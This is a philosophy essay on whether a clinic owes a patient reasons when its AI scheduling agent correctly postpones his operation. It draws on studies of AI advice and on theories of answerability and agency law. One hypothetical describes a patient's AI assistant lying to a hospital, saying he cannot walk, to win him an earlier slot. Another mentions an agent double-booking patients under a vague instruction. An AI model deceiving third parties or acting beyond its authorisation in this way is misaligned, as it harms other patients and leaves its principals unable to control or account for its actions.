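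This supports the outcome view less than it first seems to, because the researchers defined an accurate system as one that makes few mistakes, and they admit that this may have made accuracy look more attractive. A system can also be accurate about who should get a vaccine only if there is a right answer, so participants were in effect choosing between right decisions and decisions they could understand. Most of us would want the clinic to save the hand even if it could never tell us why, but we wouldn't necessarily give up the explanation if the clinic could provide both. In Sam's case it can, because his records and the other patient's show what justified the move.

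Citizens' juries, in which members of the public hear evidence and discuss it, have considered the same choice. Their members seemed to value explanations less in healthcare than elsewhere. Their reasons for wanting explanations included helping people to improve their future prospects and finding biases in the system. Someone who thinks that reasons matter only for acting well could accept both. But jurors are advising on policy, so they naturally think about what explanations are good for, and Sam might think about it differently.

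People also notice when an AI system answers moral questions without giving reasons. In one study, people questioned Delphi, a system trained to answer moral questions, through either a website or a humanlike robot. They rated its moral competence highly in both forms and found it trustworthy, but they faulted it for not justifying its answers and were hesitant to rely on such systems in future. It is unclear whether justifications would have made them less hesitant.

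### Moral advice with and without reasons

In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) used everyday dilemmas to test whether a system that gives good reasons persuades people more than one that gives none. In one dilemma, someone has agreed to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200, and then finds that it would sell for $300 online.

In their first study, participants read advice from a language model, which the researchers attributed either to ChatGPT or to a human with a doctorate in philosophy. Participants rated the human as more reliable, but the advice influenced their answers about equally either way. In the second study, participants first asked a system called AdviceAI some questions of their own. For half of them, the researchers had instructed it to give useless answers. It told one participant, who had asked about a lazy project team,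 to try daily interpretive dance and keep at least three varieties of potted plant. Participants who had seen such answers rated the system much lower, but its later advice about the dilemma changed their judgments about as much as it changed everyone else's.

The third study, with 663 participants, varied the reasons. The system always recommended the selfish option, such as selling the laptop online. Some participants read sensible reasons for this, some read only the recommendation and a neutral restatement of the dilemma, and some read absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated. The advice without reasons moved people about seven points (on a scale of 100) towards the recommendation, and sensible reasons made it no more persuasive. The absurd reasons moved people about seven points away from it. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer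 to a recommendation if it "seems good enough", rather than because they find its reasons convincing. They add that they hadn't predicted the effect of the absurd reasons, so it needs further testing.

The main result has another possible explanation. The restatement reminded participants that they could sell the laptop for $300 instead of $200, which is the obvious reason for selling it online. The longer advice mostly elaborated on that. So people may have been responding to a reason in both cases, and may have found the extra ones unimpressive. To rule this out, a study would need a dilemma with an important consideration that people are unlikely to think of themselves. Landes and colleagues do cite a 2026 study by Krügel and others that used a different kind of dilemma and found that a short justification made ChatGPT's advice no more persuasive.

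People also seem to be poor judges of what reasons do to them. Participants who read the sensible reasons said that these had made them rethink their answers more than the other participants did, but their answers moved no further than those of people who read the restatement. If the clinic sent its patients a questionnaire about its explanations, it might learn which ones patients liked, but not whether anyone had taken in the reasons. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that asking an AI system for its reasons will lead people to rely on it only when they should. (Whether those reasons are faithful is a further problem.)

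These participants were asking for advice, though, and had no complaint against the system. Someone deciding what to do with a laptop can take a recommendation and ignore the reasons. Sam isn't deciding anything, so a recommendation without reasons is of no use to him.

### People on the losing side

Studies of people who have actually lost something are closer to Sam's case. In 1990 Jerald Greenberg published a study of factories where the company had temporarily cut wages by 15 per cent. The company fully explained to workers at one factory why the cut was necessary and expressed regret, but told workers at another very little. Employee theft rose at both factories, but considerably more at the second, where workers also felt more unfairly paid.

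This suggests that an explanation can change how people take a loss, even when it doesn't reduce the loss. But the workers who got the full explanation also got more sympathy, so it is hard to say how much of the difference was due to the reasons. A fall in theft also doesn't show that the company owed its workers an explanation. A company that only wanted to prevent theft would have had no use for the explanation if cameras had worked better. Cameras would not have satisfied workers who thought they deserved to be told why they had lost 15 per cent of their pay.

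Less is known about people whom an AI system has turned down. Binns and colleagues (2018) asked participants to imagine decisions by an algorithm, such as the refusal of a loan, and gave them different kinds of explanation. One kind listed how much each fact about the applicant had counted, and another described a similar earlier case. The kind of explanation mattered mainly to participants who saw more than one, and no kind was clearly the best. Some participants objected to judging anyone this way, and one complained that it was "reducing a human being to a percentage". Explaining how the percentage was calculated wouldn't answer that complaint. If Sam felt the same way about the clinic's agent, he could accept every figure in its records and still want someone at the clinic to think about his case.

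## Whether a right decision still calls for reasons

Suppose the agent is never wrong, so Sam accepts every figure in its records. Whenever it postpones an operation, that operation ought to wait. It considers everything relevant, including facts that patients forget to mention, and everyone knows this. So when the message arrives, Sam is sure he should wait three more weeks, but he doesn't know why.

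In this imaginary case, nobody needs reasons to catch mistakes. Sam doesn't need them for assurance, and the clinic can't use his reply to improve the agent. We can therefore use this case to test whether a given argument for giving people reasons depends on the possibility of error.

The case is a less reliable guide to our own reactions because we may still half-suspect the agent, just as people who heard about the brother and sister tended not to believe that the act was harmless. If it seems that Sam deserves an answer, we may just be picturing a real clinic.

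### The case that the clinic owes nothing more

Contractualists ask whether the clinic could justify its conduct to Sam, and it could. The clinic seems to have given Sam everything it owed him before he picked up the phone, just as someone who repays a loan in full doesn't also owe the lender a conversation about it.

It is also unclear what Sam would do with an answer. He can't use it to correct the decision, and he already knows he ought to wait. He may be curious, and a kind manager would tell him about the hand, but people often do kind things they don't owe anyone.

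Someone who takes this view can also explain why silence bothers us. In real life, officials who won't explain themselves often have something to hide, so we learn to resent their silence. We may still resent it in an imaginary case where they have nothing to hide.

In some countries a jury can convict someone without giving any reasons, but by then the defendant has sat through a trial, where he heard the case against him and had a chance to answer it. Sam had no such exchange with the clinic and only got a message on his phone. So even though a conviction is far more serious than a moved knee operation, the example of juries doesn't show that the clinic can move the operation without giving reasons.

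Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that in most cases people have no right to most kinds of explanation of an algorithmic decision. Among the rights they consider is a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision, which is close to what Sam wants. According to a summary by MINT Research, a group with which both are affiliated, they hold that a general right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. Even if they are right, Sam might have a claim to an explanation because of something particular to his case, such as what the clinic told him when he booked.

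### The case that Sam can still ask why

A veterinary hospital could use the same agent to schedule operations on dogs. The agent would give each dog's pain the right weight, and it might make a lame dog wait so that another could keep its leg. Nobody would owe the lame dog a reason, because the dog couldn't use one.

If the clinic weighs Sam's pain perfectly and then tells him nothing, it treats him just as the hospital treats the dog. Unlike the dog, Sam can have a view about whether his pain should come second to someone else's need. He can put that view to the manager, listen to her reply and change his mind. To take this ability seriously, the clinic has to let him make his objection himself and have someone answer it, rather than only entering it into a calculation on his behalf.

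Giving Sam the reason would change his position, though a critic will call it an empty ceremony because the agent is always right and nothing Sam says could change the result. For now, he can only put up with the wait. Once he knows about the hand, he can agree that it is a good reason for him to wait, and he may even be glad to.

Perfect accuracy makes it more tempting for the clinic to ask Sam to take its word, but Dishaw doesn't count that as justifying oneself. He adds that a person who justifies herself treats the other person as a moral equal, because she appeals to his judgement and not to her own authority. If Dishaw is right, the clinic doesn't justify itself to Sam by asking him to take its word, even if that word is certain to be true.

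It would also be strange if getting a decision right removed the duty to justify it. Dishaw points out that people can justify only what they were right to do, and should apologise instead when they have wronged someone. So if being right cancelled the duty to justify, nobody would ever have that duty.

In his example, someone permissibly breaks a promise. Suppose a plumber has worked for you for twenty years and has never missed an appointment without an excellent reason. One day you wait at home for him and he doesn't come. You are sure he had a good reason, but if you ask him what happened and he refuses to say, he seems to be treating you badly. This is a human version of Sam's case, and it doesn't depend on friendship, though the camping trip example may.

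None of this shows that the duty to explain is weighty. If the clinic had to choose between an agent whose decisions are always right but can't be explained and a clerk who explains everything but occasionally makes a mistake that leads to a patient losing a hand, it should choose the agent. The clinic would then have a good enough reason for not giving Sam the explanation it owed him, but it should at least admit that it had failed to give him one.

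### What gives rise to the duty

Dishaw mentions three things that can give someone a duty to justify herself: having permissibly infringed another person's rights, being in a position of power, and being confronted by someone with standing. He offers this as his own view without arguing for it, so each is worth checking against Sam's case.

A person infringes a right when she acts against it, which she may do if something more important is at stake. Whether Sam had a right to his slot depends on what the clinic told him. If it promised him the date, it broke that promise by moving him, though with good reason. But if its letter said that urgent cases might displace him, he had a right to the slot only if nobody needed it more, so the clinic infringed no right by moving him.

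The clinic has power over Sam whatever the letter said. *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* (Lazar 2022) defines power as the ability to shape the prospects, options and attitudes of people who cannot do the same in return. The clinic decides when Sam's pain will end, and he has no comparable power over the clinic.

But power is too common to be enough by itself. A supermarket has some power over the people who live nearby, but it hardly owes each of them an answer when it stops selling their favourite bread. It presumably also matters how much the person stands to lose and how easily he could go elsewhere. Sam has a lot to lose, and he probably can't find another surgeon in three weeks.

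Sam has also confronted the clinic by ringing it, and his three extra weeks of pain seem to give him standing. If so, his call gives the clinic a duty it may not have had before.

None of these grounds includes the possibility that the clinic was wrong. A defender of the outcome view could reply that these grounds matter only as warning signs of a mistake, because powerful people often abuse their power and people who complain have often noticed a problem. This is plausible for power and complaints but less so for broken promises, since you didn't suspect that the plumber stayed away without good reason.

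### Knowing the rules

*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh 2022) begins with Kafka's *The Trial*, in which Josef K. is arrested and eventually executed without being told the charge or the rules of the court. Vredenburgh compares him with schoolteachers in Washington, D.C. The city used a complex, proprietary model to identify poorly performing teachers, and those who lost their jobs couldn't find anyone to explain why.

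She argues that these people lacked informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent their interests to decision-makers and pursue them within an institution. She thinks this ability matters most in hierarchical institutions that people can't realistically avoid. A right to explanation must protect a weighty interest that is under threat, do so better than the alternatives, and impose only burdens that nobody could reasonably reject. She argues that it meets these conditions.

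Informed self-advocacy includes being able to hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. Vredenburgh describes an Australian system for detecting overpaid welfare benefits, which assumed that people earned the same amount throughout the year. It therefore demanded money from seasonal workers who had properly claimed benefits while out of work. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could contest these demands without knowing exactly how the system had handled their own case.

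She also explains why evidence of a mistake often isn't enough. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for several jobs he was qualified for, and every employer rejected him after a personality test. A friend told him he had scored "red". His father, a retired lawyer, saw possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants don't have a lawyer in the family and would need someone to tell them why the employer thought the test was relevant.

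If a system never makes a mistake and never treats anyone unfairly, this part of her argument no longer applies. But people also need to know the rules to plan. Suppose that Josef K. was guilty and that the court never convicted an innocent person. It would still be unjust to execute him under a law that nobody had let him read, because he had no chance to obey it. Sam has less at stake, but he can't sensibly arrange time off work without knowing whether the clinic could move him again or whether he could prevent it.

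Vredenburgh also thinks people should be able to influence the rules. One reason is that they are often the best judges of their own interests, though this reason wouldn't apply if the agent already understood those interests perfectly. Another is that influence gives people some control over the rules that shape their lives, which they would lack even if a perfect agent wrote the rules.

Much of her argument therefore holds even with perfect accuracy, but that part mainly concerns the rules. She asks institutions to describe their rules at a high level and to give the main reasons for them. The clinic could do most of this in a leaflet before it moved anyone. Sam could read the leaflet, plan accordingly, and still not know which urgent need he lost his slot to.

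### Power that the public can check

Lazar is less concerned with what explanations let the individual do. He thinks power is in tension with freedom and equality even when people use it well, so they must use it within limits, follow proper procedures and have a right to use it. In his view, they have that right only if the people subject to the power authorise it. Those people can't properly authorise the power, or keep it within limits, unless they can find out how it is being used. He calls this the publicity requirement.

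Lazar illustrates this with a town that appoints a thousand litter constables at random, by a secret process that leaves no record. One of them orders you to pick up rubbish you didn't drop. She cannot show that the town appointed her, and he concludes that the attempt to give her authority has failed.

He also replies to London's argument that accuracy matters more than explanation. He says a similar argument would excuse a wise and benign dictator, whom we would still have good reason to overthrow.

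In another of Lazar's examples, which is close to our imaginary case, someone bases every decision on her horoscope and, by chance, everything goes well. Lazar thinks she is less self-determining than a person who makes the same choices and understands why they are right, and that a community relying on systems nobody understands is in a similar position. People who follow a perfect agent differ from the horoscope reader because they know the agent is reliable, whereas she is only lucky. They are more like someone who takes excellent advice. But they still can't say why they live as they do, and they have no reasons that they could endorse or reject.

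Lazar's argument therefore applies even if every decision is correct, because it concerns how the clinic came to decide and who allowed it to. For the same reason, he wouldn't be satisfied if the manager told Sam about the hand. In the variant where the agent favours hand operations because they earn more, her answer would justify the decision but hide what the public most needs to know.

But this argument helps Sam less than one might expect, because Lazar thinks the duty to explain is owed primarily to the political community and partly to the people a decision affects. Decisions must be explainable on request, in terms a reasonably competent citizen could follow, and it may be enough to explain the system as a whole. A clinic that opened its records to a public inspector could meet Lazar's standard without speaking to Sam.

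It is also unclear how far the argument applies to a clinic. Lazar distinguishes organisations that exercise power in the community's name, or on its behalf, from those that exercise it only with the community's permission. A public hospital that rations treatment belongs in the first group. A private clinic may belong in the second, and Lazar accepts that the full procedural standards may not apply to it.

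He also tolerates some opacity in medicine, where trials can verify that a treatment works, patients have good reason to trust their doctors, and doctor and patient want the same thing. That exception fits choosing a drug for a patient better than choosing which patient gets a slot. Sam and the person with the injured hand wanted the same slot, so the clinic couldn't simply act in its patient's interests.

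### Being considered by a person

Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, think that people who argue about disclosure have overlooked the duty to give people due consideration, which requires a way of deciding that responds properly to their moral claims. A judge who decides on bail by tossing a coin fails in this duty and wrongs the defendant, even if she freely tells him how she decided. They conclude that decision-makers should often avoid relying on systems whose rules nobody can discover, because nobody can check that such a system gives people this consideration.

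Due consideration partly concerns how decision-makers establish the facts. They should use accurate methods and not ignore readily available evidence. In one example, a program rates a defendant as dangerous because of his criminal record, without taking into account a neurologist's testimony that a brain tumour caused the crimes and that surgeons have since removed it. A perfect agent would take that testimony into account.

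However, a system can reach the right answer using evidence it shouldn't use. Grant and colleagues think a prosecutor acts unfairly if he uses an illegal wiretap against a defendant he knows to be guilty. Suppose the clinic's agent read patients' private messages to work out which of them could cope with a delay. Sam could object even though the agent was right about him.

In their main thought experiment, computer scientists learn to build a model of any juror that applies the same rules to the same evidence and perfectly predicts how that juror would vote. The courts then select jurors in the usual way, send them home and let the models decide. The models make the same errors the jurors would have made, so they decide exactly as well as the jurors would have.

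Grant and colleagues think something is still wrong even if the defendant can find out everything about how the models reached their verdict, because nobody has thought about his case and taken responsibility for convicting him. He has not received what they call agential consideration, in which a moral agent reasons in good faith about what she owes the person before deciding. In some countries defendants have a legal right to a jury of their peers, which may account for part of our reaction. But it would also be disturbing to learn that your partner had let a program decide about your surgery while you were unconscious, and no such law applies there.

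This argument holds even if the decisions are always right, but it supports agential consideration more than the giving of reasons. A juror who thinks hard about the case and then says only "guilty" has given the defendant that consideration, which a program hasn't done just because it prints a flawless explanation. If the manager reads the agent's reasons to Sam, she may answer his question without addressing his complaint that nobody thought about him.

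She could do better by opening both patients' files and deciding for herself whether he should wait. It would be late, but she could then tell him that she had looked at his case and stood by the decision. Just approving whatever the agent had done wouldn't help. Grant and colleagues note that a person who defers to a system without further thought adds nothing.

It is hard to say whether the clinic owed Sam this before it moved him. Most of their examples involve higher stakes, such as criminal punishment and killing in war, and they accept that the benefits of automation can outweigh the duty. For a three-week delay, it may be enough for a person to consider the cases of patients who object.

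### Confidentiality, secrecy and small delays

The reason for moving Sam is a fact about another patient's health, which the clinic has a duty to keep private. Usually it can give Sam the reason and protect her privacy by leaving out her name. But in a small town where everyone has heard about the accident at the sawmill, the manager might have to say only that someone else risked permanent damage. That is still a justification, though Sam would learn less from it. If he pressed for more, the manager could explain why she couldn't give it.

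Secrecy can also be necessary to stop people from exploiting a system. Lazar mentions search engines, which businesses would manipulate if they knew exactly how the rankings worked, and armed forces, which can't explain their decisions to the enemy. He proposes explaining such systems to the public's representatives, in secure conditions if necessary. That fits a duty owed to the community, but if someone were personally owed an explanation, it would go to a representative instead of to them.

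The clinic has a milder version of this problem. If patients learned that the agent rarely moves people who would lose wages, some would exaggerate their losses. That is a reason not to publish every detail of the rules, but Sam can't exploit the fact that another patient had injured her hand.

If the agent had moved Sam's operation by only ten minutes, the clinic would probably have owed him nothing. Vredenburgh doesn't apply her right to explanation when the stakes are low. When they are high, she demands more from institutions that distribute harms or entitlements than from those that distribute benefits. But Lazar observes that a decision-maker who affects many people slightly may have a great deal of power. A hospital that made every patient wait ten minutes to save money might owe the public an account of the policy, even if it didn't owe one to each patient.

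### Ten thousand decisions a day

Suppose a national booking service uses the agent to make 10,000 changes a day. If its staff spent five minutes explaining each one, they would need about 833 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than a hundred people, many of whom could be looking after patients instead. But if only 1 per cent of patients ask for an explanation, one member of staff could give all 100 explanations in about 8 hours.

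The real figure would probably be higher, because people who call to complain tend to want more than five minutes. At half an hour each, those 100 calls would take 50 hours, or a day's work for six or seven people. That still seems manageable for a service of that size.

The number of decisions is a good objection to a duty to volunteer reasons in conversation, because that duty applies whether or not anyone asks. It is a weak objection to a duty to be ready to give reasons, which only requires the service to be able to answer and to do so when someone with standing asks.

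Sam's clinic clearly seems to have a duty to be ready to give its reasons, because of its power over him and what he stands to lose. Whether it should also have volunteered them may depend on whether the booking was a promise. Someone who breaks a promise should normally say why without waiting to be asked. If the clinic had promised Sam his date, its message should have included a sentence about the more urgent case. The agent could add such a sentence automatically, so this would take little effort even for 10,000 messages.

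Even if only 100 patients ask for reasons, the service has to be able to find them for all 10,000 changes, because it can't know in advance which patients will ask. It can do this if its records show what made each change right. If nobody could work out what made a change right, the service would be failing in its duty even on a day when nobody rang, although the benefits of using the agent might excuse the failure.

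The patients who ask may also not be the ones with the most to complain about. Some people don't know that they can ask, or find it hard to argue with a hospital. Vredenburgh therefore thinks institutions should provide free experts and advocates. She cites a pilot scheme in Indiana that automated decisions about welfare. People received notices of "failure to cooperate" and couldn't tell what they had done wrong. Previously they could have phoned a caseworker, who might have told them they had forgotten to sign a form. If a booking service removed its telephone number, the calls would stop, but that wouldn't mean patients had fewer questions.

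## Who owes the answer when an AI acts for someone

If Sam does find a number to ring, somebody has to decide who should speak to him. The agent moved his operation, the clinic deployed the agent, and a software company built it. Sam could ask both the clinic and the company and still get no answer. The receptionist could tell him that the system decides these things, the manager could refer him to the software company, and the company could reply that it doesn't discuss its customers' patients.

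Coeckelbergh thinks discussions of responsibility for technology tend to overlook the person in Sam's position. He calls this person the "responsibility patient", meaning someone who is affected by an action and can demand reasons for it. People who want AI systems to be explainable usually have the user in mind. A judge who lengthens a prison sentence on a program's advice, without knowing why the program gave it, doesn't fully know what she is doing. Coeckelbergh adds that she also fails the prisoner, who can reasonably ask her why the sentence is longer.

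The prisoner at least knows whom to ask, but Sam may not. He could have a claim against the agent itself, the clinic as its principal, whoever built or deployed the agent, or several at once.

### Whether the agent could owe Sam anything

Coeckelbergh assumes that an AI agent can't itself be responsible, because AI systems lack freedom and awareness. Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, argues that this standard is too high. When people hold one another responsible in ordinary life, they look for and encourage a modest kind of agency that some robots could also have. If someone could build a robot that followed moral rules, it might be responsible enough to belong to the moral community.

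Kropf (2026), in *Should Care Robots Answer?*, takes a position in between. He argues that robots that help care for patients can be answerable without being accountable. He uses "accountable" to mean open to full moral praise or blame. On his view, people may demand an explanation from whoever acted if the action affected their interests, or if they have another good reason to ask, such as preserving trust among people who live together. He thinks this can apply to robots as well as to nurses.

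Kropf thinks a good explanation must be sincere and reflect moral standards that others could broadly accept. In his example, a nurse and a patient in a care home both contribute to another patient's injury. If the patient explains that she enjoys hurting people, she is being honest, but she shows no concern for anyone else. The nurse gives a better explanation by saying that he didn't mean it and is sorry, even if he has no idea how it happened. Robots can give simple answers, but Kropf doesn't think current ones can be sincere in the way a good explanation requires.

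His view fits some of what happens in a care home. If a robot brings a resident the wrong lunch, she will naturally ask the robot why. But it can make sense to ask a machine even if it doesn't owe her a reply. Jonker's account of directed duties suggests we can test who owes the reply by asking who should apologise and make amends if it never comes. The robot has nothing of its own to make amends with, so the care home should send someone to do this. The resident may therefore be right to ask the robot even though the care home owes her the answer.

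We can work out whom Sam has a claim against without settling whether machines can owe anyone anything. If the agent can't, Sam's claim is against the people and organisations behind it, or he has no claim at all. If it can, he also has a claim against the agent, which a message from the agent might meet. But that message wouldn't release the clinic from answering to him. If a surgeon had moved his operation, she could explain her own decision, and Sam could still ask the clinic why it lets surgeons change dates without telling anyone.

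Kiener quotes the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, who says that responsibility isn't like a pie, with smaller slices for each person as more people share it. So the clinic has the same duty to Sam whether or not the agent has one too. Even if the agent had a duty to explain, Sam couldn't rely on it, because the clinic might replace the agent with a new version next week, and it is unclear whether the new version would inherit the duty.

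### Kiener's test, party by party

Kiener's test has a causation clause and an obligation clause, and contributing to the harm is enough to satisfy the first. Here is how the test seems to apply to Sam's three extra weeks of pain:

| Party | Contributed to the wait? | Had an obligation to guard against it? |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic, and the managers who chose the agent | Yes | Yes, because Sam is their patient |
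| The software company | Yes | Yes for faulty postponements, but less clearly for justified ones |
| The patient with the injured hand | Yes | No |
| The receptionist | No | Yes, to the extent that her job allows |
| The agent | Yes | Only if it can have obligations |

Both clauses matter. The patient with the injured hand is part of the reason Sam has to wait, but nobody would expect her to explain herself to him. The receptionist has to take Sam's call, but she had nothing to do with the change.

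The software company's responsibility is harder to determine. Kiener thinks everyone who develops or uses an AI system shares an obligation to guard against its usual risks, and that each person also has obligations specific to their role. For a self-driving car, engineers should build in fail-safes, testers should try it in unusual conditions, and interface designers should make sure the user can tell what the car is doing. The people who built the clinic's agent presumably have similar obligations.

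But the agent's job includes postponing operations, so the company can hardly have to guard against every postponement. If it only has to guard against bad ones, it doesn't meet the second clause here, because this postponement was right. If it has to protect patients from prolonged pain, as the clinic does, it meets the clause. Kiener says that these obligations concern specific types of harm, but this leaves open how broadly to describe the type. His lorry driver example avoids this problem because running people over isn't part of a driver's job. The narrower description seems more plausible for the company, which has never met Sam, whereas the clinic took him on as a patient.

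The test also covers only harm. If a slot had come free and the agent had offered it to someone else, Sam would have missed a benefit without being worse off than before, and we couldn't use the test to decide whether anyone owed him an explanation. But Kiener offers it only as a sufficient condition, so the clinic might still owe Sam an explanation on other grounds, such as its power over him.

In one of Kiener's examples, Carol has designed software that makes a car speed up when the road looks clear, and Dan has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip less well on wet roads. One foggy day the software mistakes a brief gap in the fog for a clear road, and the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Kiener thinks Carol and Dan are each answerable for the whole crash, not just part of it. Sam's case may be similar. Perhaps the company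 designed the agent to look for the easiest booking to move, and the clinic told it to make room for urgent hand injuries.

By contrast, someone who would have caused the harm if nobody else had isn't answerable for it. Suppose a clerk checks the list at nine every morning and would have moved Sam herself if the agent hadn't done it first. She didn't move him, so on this view she isn't answerable.

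Kiener allows that people who contributed more may have a stronger obligation to answer, and that it may be right to approach them first. But it is hard to say who contributed more. Sara Bernstein, whose work he discusses, points out that the answer depends on what causation is. If causing something means transferring energy, a person whose action was enough by itself contributes more than one whose action needed someone else's. If it means making a difference to what happens, the second person may contribute more, because the harm wouldn't have happened without her. The receptionist couldn't use either theory to decide whom to put Sam through to.

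### Too many people to ask

Many philosophers worry about responsibility gaps, in which an AI system causes harm and nobody is morally responsible because nobody could control or foresee it. Kiener thinks the real problem is the opposite, which he calls responsibility abundance. If we count everyone who contributed to the harm and had an obligation to guard against it, then engineers, testers, regulators, designers, consultants, executives and users may all be answerable.

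It leads him to a dilemma. There are too many people to hold all of them answerable in practice, but picking out only a few would be arbitrary and unjust.

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Coeckelbergh suggests that the software developers, the car's manufacturer, Uber, the car's user, the state of Arizona as regulator, and even the pedestrian might be answerable for the death. The software had apparently treated the pedestrian as a false positive, which narrows the search to the developers, but there may have been many of them.

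He adds that a failure may come from how several things interact, such as a sensor and the software that reads it, so investigators have to deal with "many things" as well as many hands. They also need to know who did what and when, which is impossible if nobody kept a record. Some of the people who know most may also have a reason to misrepresent their part.

The first half of the dilemma is convincing, since Sam doesn't want forty phone calls. The second half is more convincing about blame than about answers. It would be unjust to punish one engineer for something that forty people did, because punishment is a serious burden and the other thirty-nine would escape it. Explaining itself to Sam is a much lighter burden for the clinic. His choice of the clinic also isn't arbitrary, because he is its patient and it has his records.

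Critics may reply that they are worried about a gap in blame, which won't be filled no matter how many people owe explanations. Kiener responds that once people can reliably get answers, it is unclear why they would also need someone to blame, unless the answers reveal that somebody was at fault. This response seems right in Sam's case, because the decision was correct. It is less satisfying if someone loses a hand because of a flaw in the agent that nobody could have foreseen. She might get an honest explanation from everyone involved and still find it unjust that so many people contributed to her injury and she can't properly resent any of them.

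### Volunteering to answer

In 2022, Kiener proposed that a person can make herself answerable for harm an AI system has caused simply by declaring that she is. The clinic's manager could do this by telling Sam that she takes responsibility for the change.

He compares this with promising. If you promise to help someone move house, you give her control over something that was up to you, because she can now hold you to it or release you from it. Someone who takes on answerability gives the injured person similar control. Sam could insist on an explanation or tell the manager not to bother. This gives him a part in what happens next, which he has not had so far.

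Only people who had some involvement in developing or using an AI system can take responsibility for what it does. If a stranger rang Sam to take responsibility for the delay, he would be baffled and perhaps insulted. A declaration of responsibility is worth more the closer the person was to the outcome and the more important their role was. Taking responsibility in this way can make someone answerable, but not blameworthy. A military commander can't make herself blameworthy for whatever an autonomous weapon does by agreeing in advance to take the blame, because blame requires fault and her agreement doesn't put her at fault.

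One objection is that people can't create responsibility out of nothing by announcing it. Kiener's later theory lets him reply that if the manager was already answerable, along with many other people, her declaration doesn't have to create responsibility. It gives Sam permission to hold her answerable, so singling her out is no longer unjust to her.

The people best placed to volunteer may prefer to keep quiet. A clinic could therefore make answering for the agent's decisions a condition of the manager's job, and print her name on every message the agent sends. This would be a good arrangement as long as she could see the agent's records and reverse its decisions.

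It would be a bad one if the clinic gave the job to someone junior who could do neither. Susienka's *Bearing the Moral Weight* quotes a report in which Karen Yeung calls people in that position "moral crumple zones" because they absorb the blame for systems they only partly control. *Why care resists coding* (2026) warns that combining AI with human care in medicine can also fragment responsibility unless the workflow's designers keep it clear that a human has to answer.

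### What the law of agency adds

The law already has rules for people who act through others, and Kolt (2026) applies those rules to AI in *Governing AI Agents*. He cites the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an authoritative summary of American agency law, under which the principal must agree that the agent will act on her behalf and under her control, and the agent must agree to do so. The relationship is fiduciary, which means the agent owes the principal loyalty.

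An agent's duties therefore run mainly to the principal, and outsiders usually look to the principal as well. If the clinic's booking clerk agrees a date with Sam, and she has the authority to do so, the agreement normally binds the clinic and not her. (If she injured him through her own carelessness, she could still be liable herself.)

A moral version of this rule seems sensible. The clinic chose to act through an agent and benefits from its work, so it can't dismiss Sam by saying that the agent did it. The clinic receives the agent's records and answers to Sam. But the law of agency mostly settles whom an agreement binds and who has to pay. A principal can honour every agreement and pay every claim without explaining anything, so the rule helps identify who should answer but doesn't show that anyone has to.

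AI agents also fit the rule badly. A program probably can't consent to anything or be loyal. Kolt argues that the usual ways of controlling agents may not work on AI agents either. A program can't be fired, as a clerk might be for moving patients for no reason. And a manager can ask a clerk at the end of the day why she moved five patients, but can't do the same with a system that makes thousands of changes for reasons nobody can interpret.

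Another difficulty is knowing what the principal has authorised. Kolt discusses a user who gives an AI agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. He asks whether this instruction carries implicit limits, and how often the agent should check with the user. The clinic could face the same questions. If it tells its agent to keep the operating theatres full, the agent may start double-booking patients. The clinic could truthfully tell the patients that it never asked for this, but they had no part in writing the instruction and could fairly ask why it was so vague.

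The legal model of principal, agent and outsider also has no obvious place for the developer, who has no counterpart when the agent is a human clerk. The software company shaped how the AI agent weighs one patient against another before the clinic gave it any instructions, and might change how it does so with an update.

The rule works for Sam largely because the clinic is both principal and deployer. It works less well when the principal is a private person. In a case that Kiener mentions, Amazon's voice assistant Alexa told a ten-year-old girl to touch a live plug with a penny. Alexa was supposed to be helping the girl, so she was both the principal and the person endangered. If the rule were that the endangered person should ask the principal for an answer, she would have had to ask herself, although Amazon was the obvious company to ask.

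Or suppose Sam's own AI assistant gets him an earlier date at another hospital by claiming, without his knowledge, that he can no longer walk. A woman called Ruth loses her slot as a result. When she finds out, Sam can tell her that he never asked the assistant to lie, and he can give the slot back, but he probably can't tell her why it lied. The company that runs the assistant has a better chance of finding out, and it allowed the assistant to deal with hospitals, so it also owes Ruth something, though not the same thing Sam owes her.

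### Answering for a decision that nobody made

Suppose the clinic's manager accepts that the clinic owes Sam an answer, but she is busy and wants a chatbot to call him. Dishaw allows people to justify themselves through an intermediary if it is only a means of communication. If the manager has read both patients' files and written down why Sam had to wait, a chatbot that reads her explanation to him seems no worse than a letter. It should also bring his reply back to her, because she can't reach an understanding with him if she never hears what he says.

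A busy clinic would be tempted to let the chatbot take the reasons from the agent's records without anyone reading them first. In that case the chatbot isn't acting as a messenger, because no person has given it a message to pass on.

Susienka thinks that when a decision matters enough, someone must bear its moral weight by endorsing it for the particular person it affects, aware of what it will mean for his life. This is part of what Darwall called recognition respect, the respect that people can claim simply because they are moral agents. Someone who reports a system's output without endorsing it doesn't show this respect, even if every expert would agree with the output. On this view, a judge who reads out a sentence that a program chose fails the defendant in a way she wouldn't if she had reached the same sentence herself.

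Susienka argues that a program wouldn't treat defendants as equals just by applying the same rules to all of them, because no one would be recognising any of them. She also objects that such systems judge people by statistics about others, when each person deserves a judgment about his own case. This second objection is less persuasive, since doctors rely on statistics too, and the clinic's agent used Sam's own records. But her point about recognition doesn't depend on it.

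Like Grant and colleagues, she wants a person to think about the case, and she also wants that person to communicate the decision. She claims a right to a human decision only in some high-stakes cases, such as a life sentence or a refusal to pay for life-saving treatment. She wants the public to deliberate about where to draw the line. Three more weeks with a bad knee probably falls below it, even though Sam has the kind of relationship with his clinic that she thinks makes these duties stronger.

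She also worries about the people who hand over their decisions. Judges who have to apply a harsh law to the person in front of them may start to ask whether it is a good law. But a manager who never has to tell a patient to wait may never ask whether the clinic should open another operating theatre.

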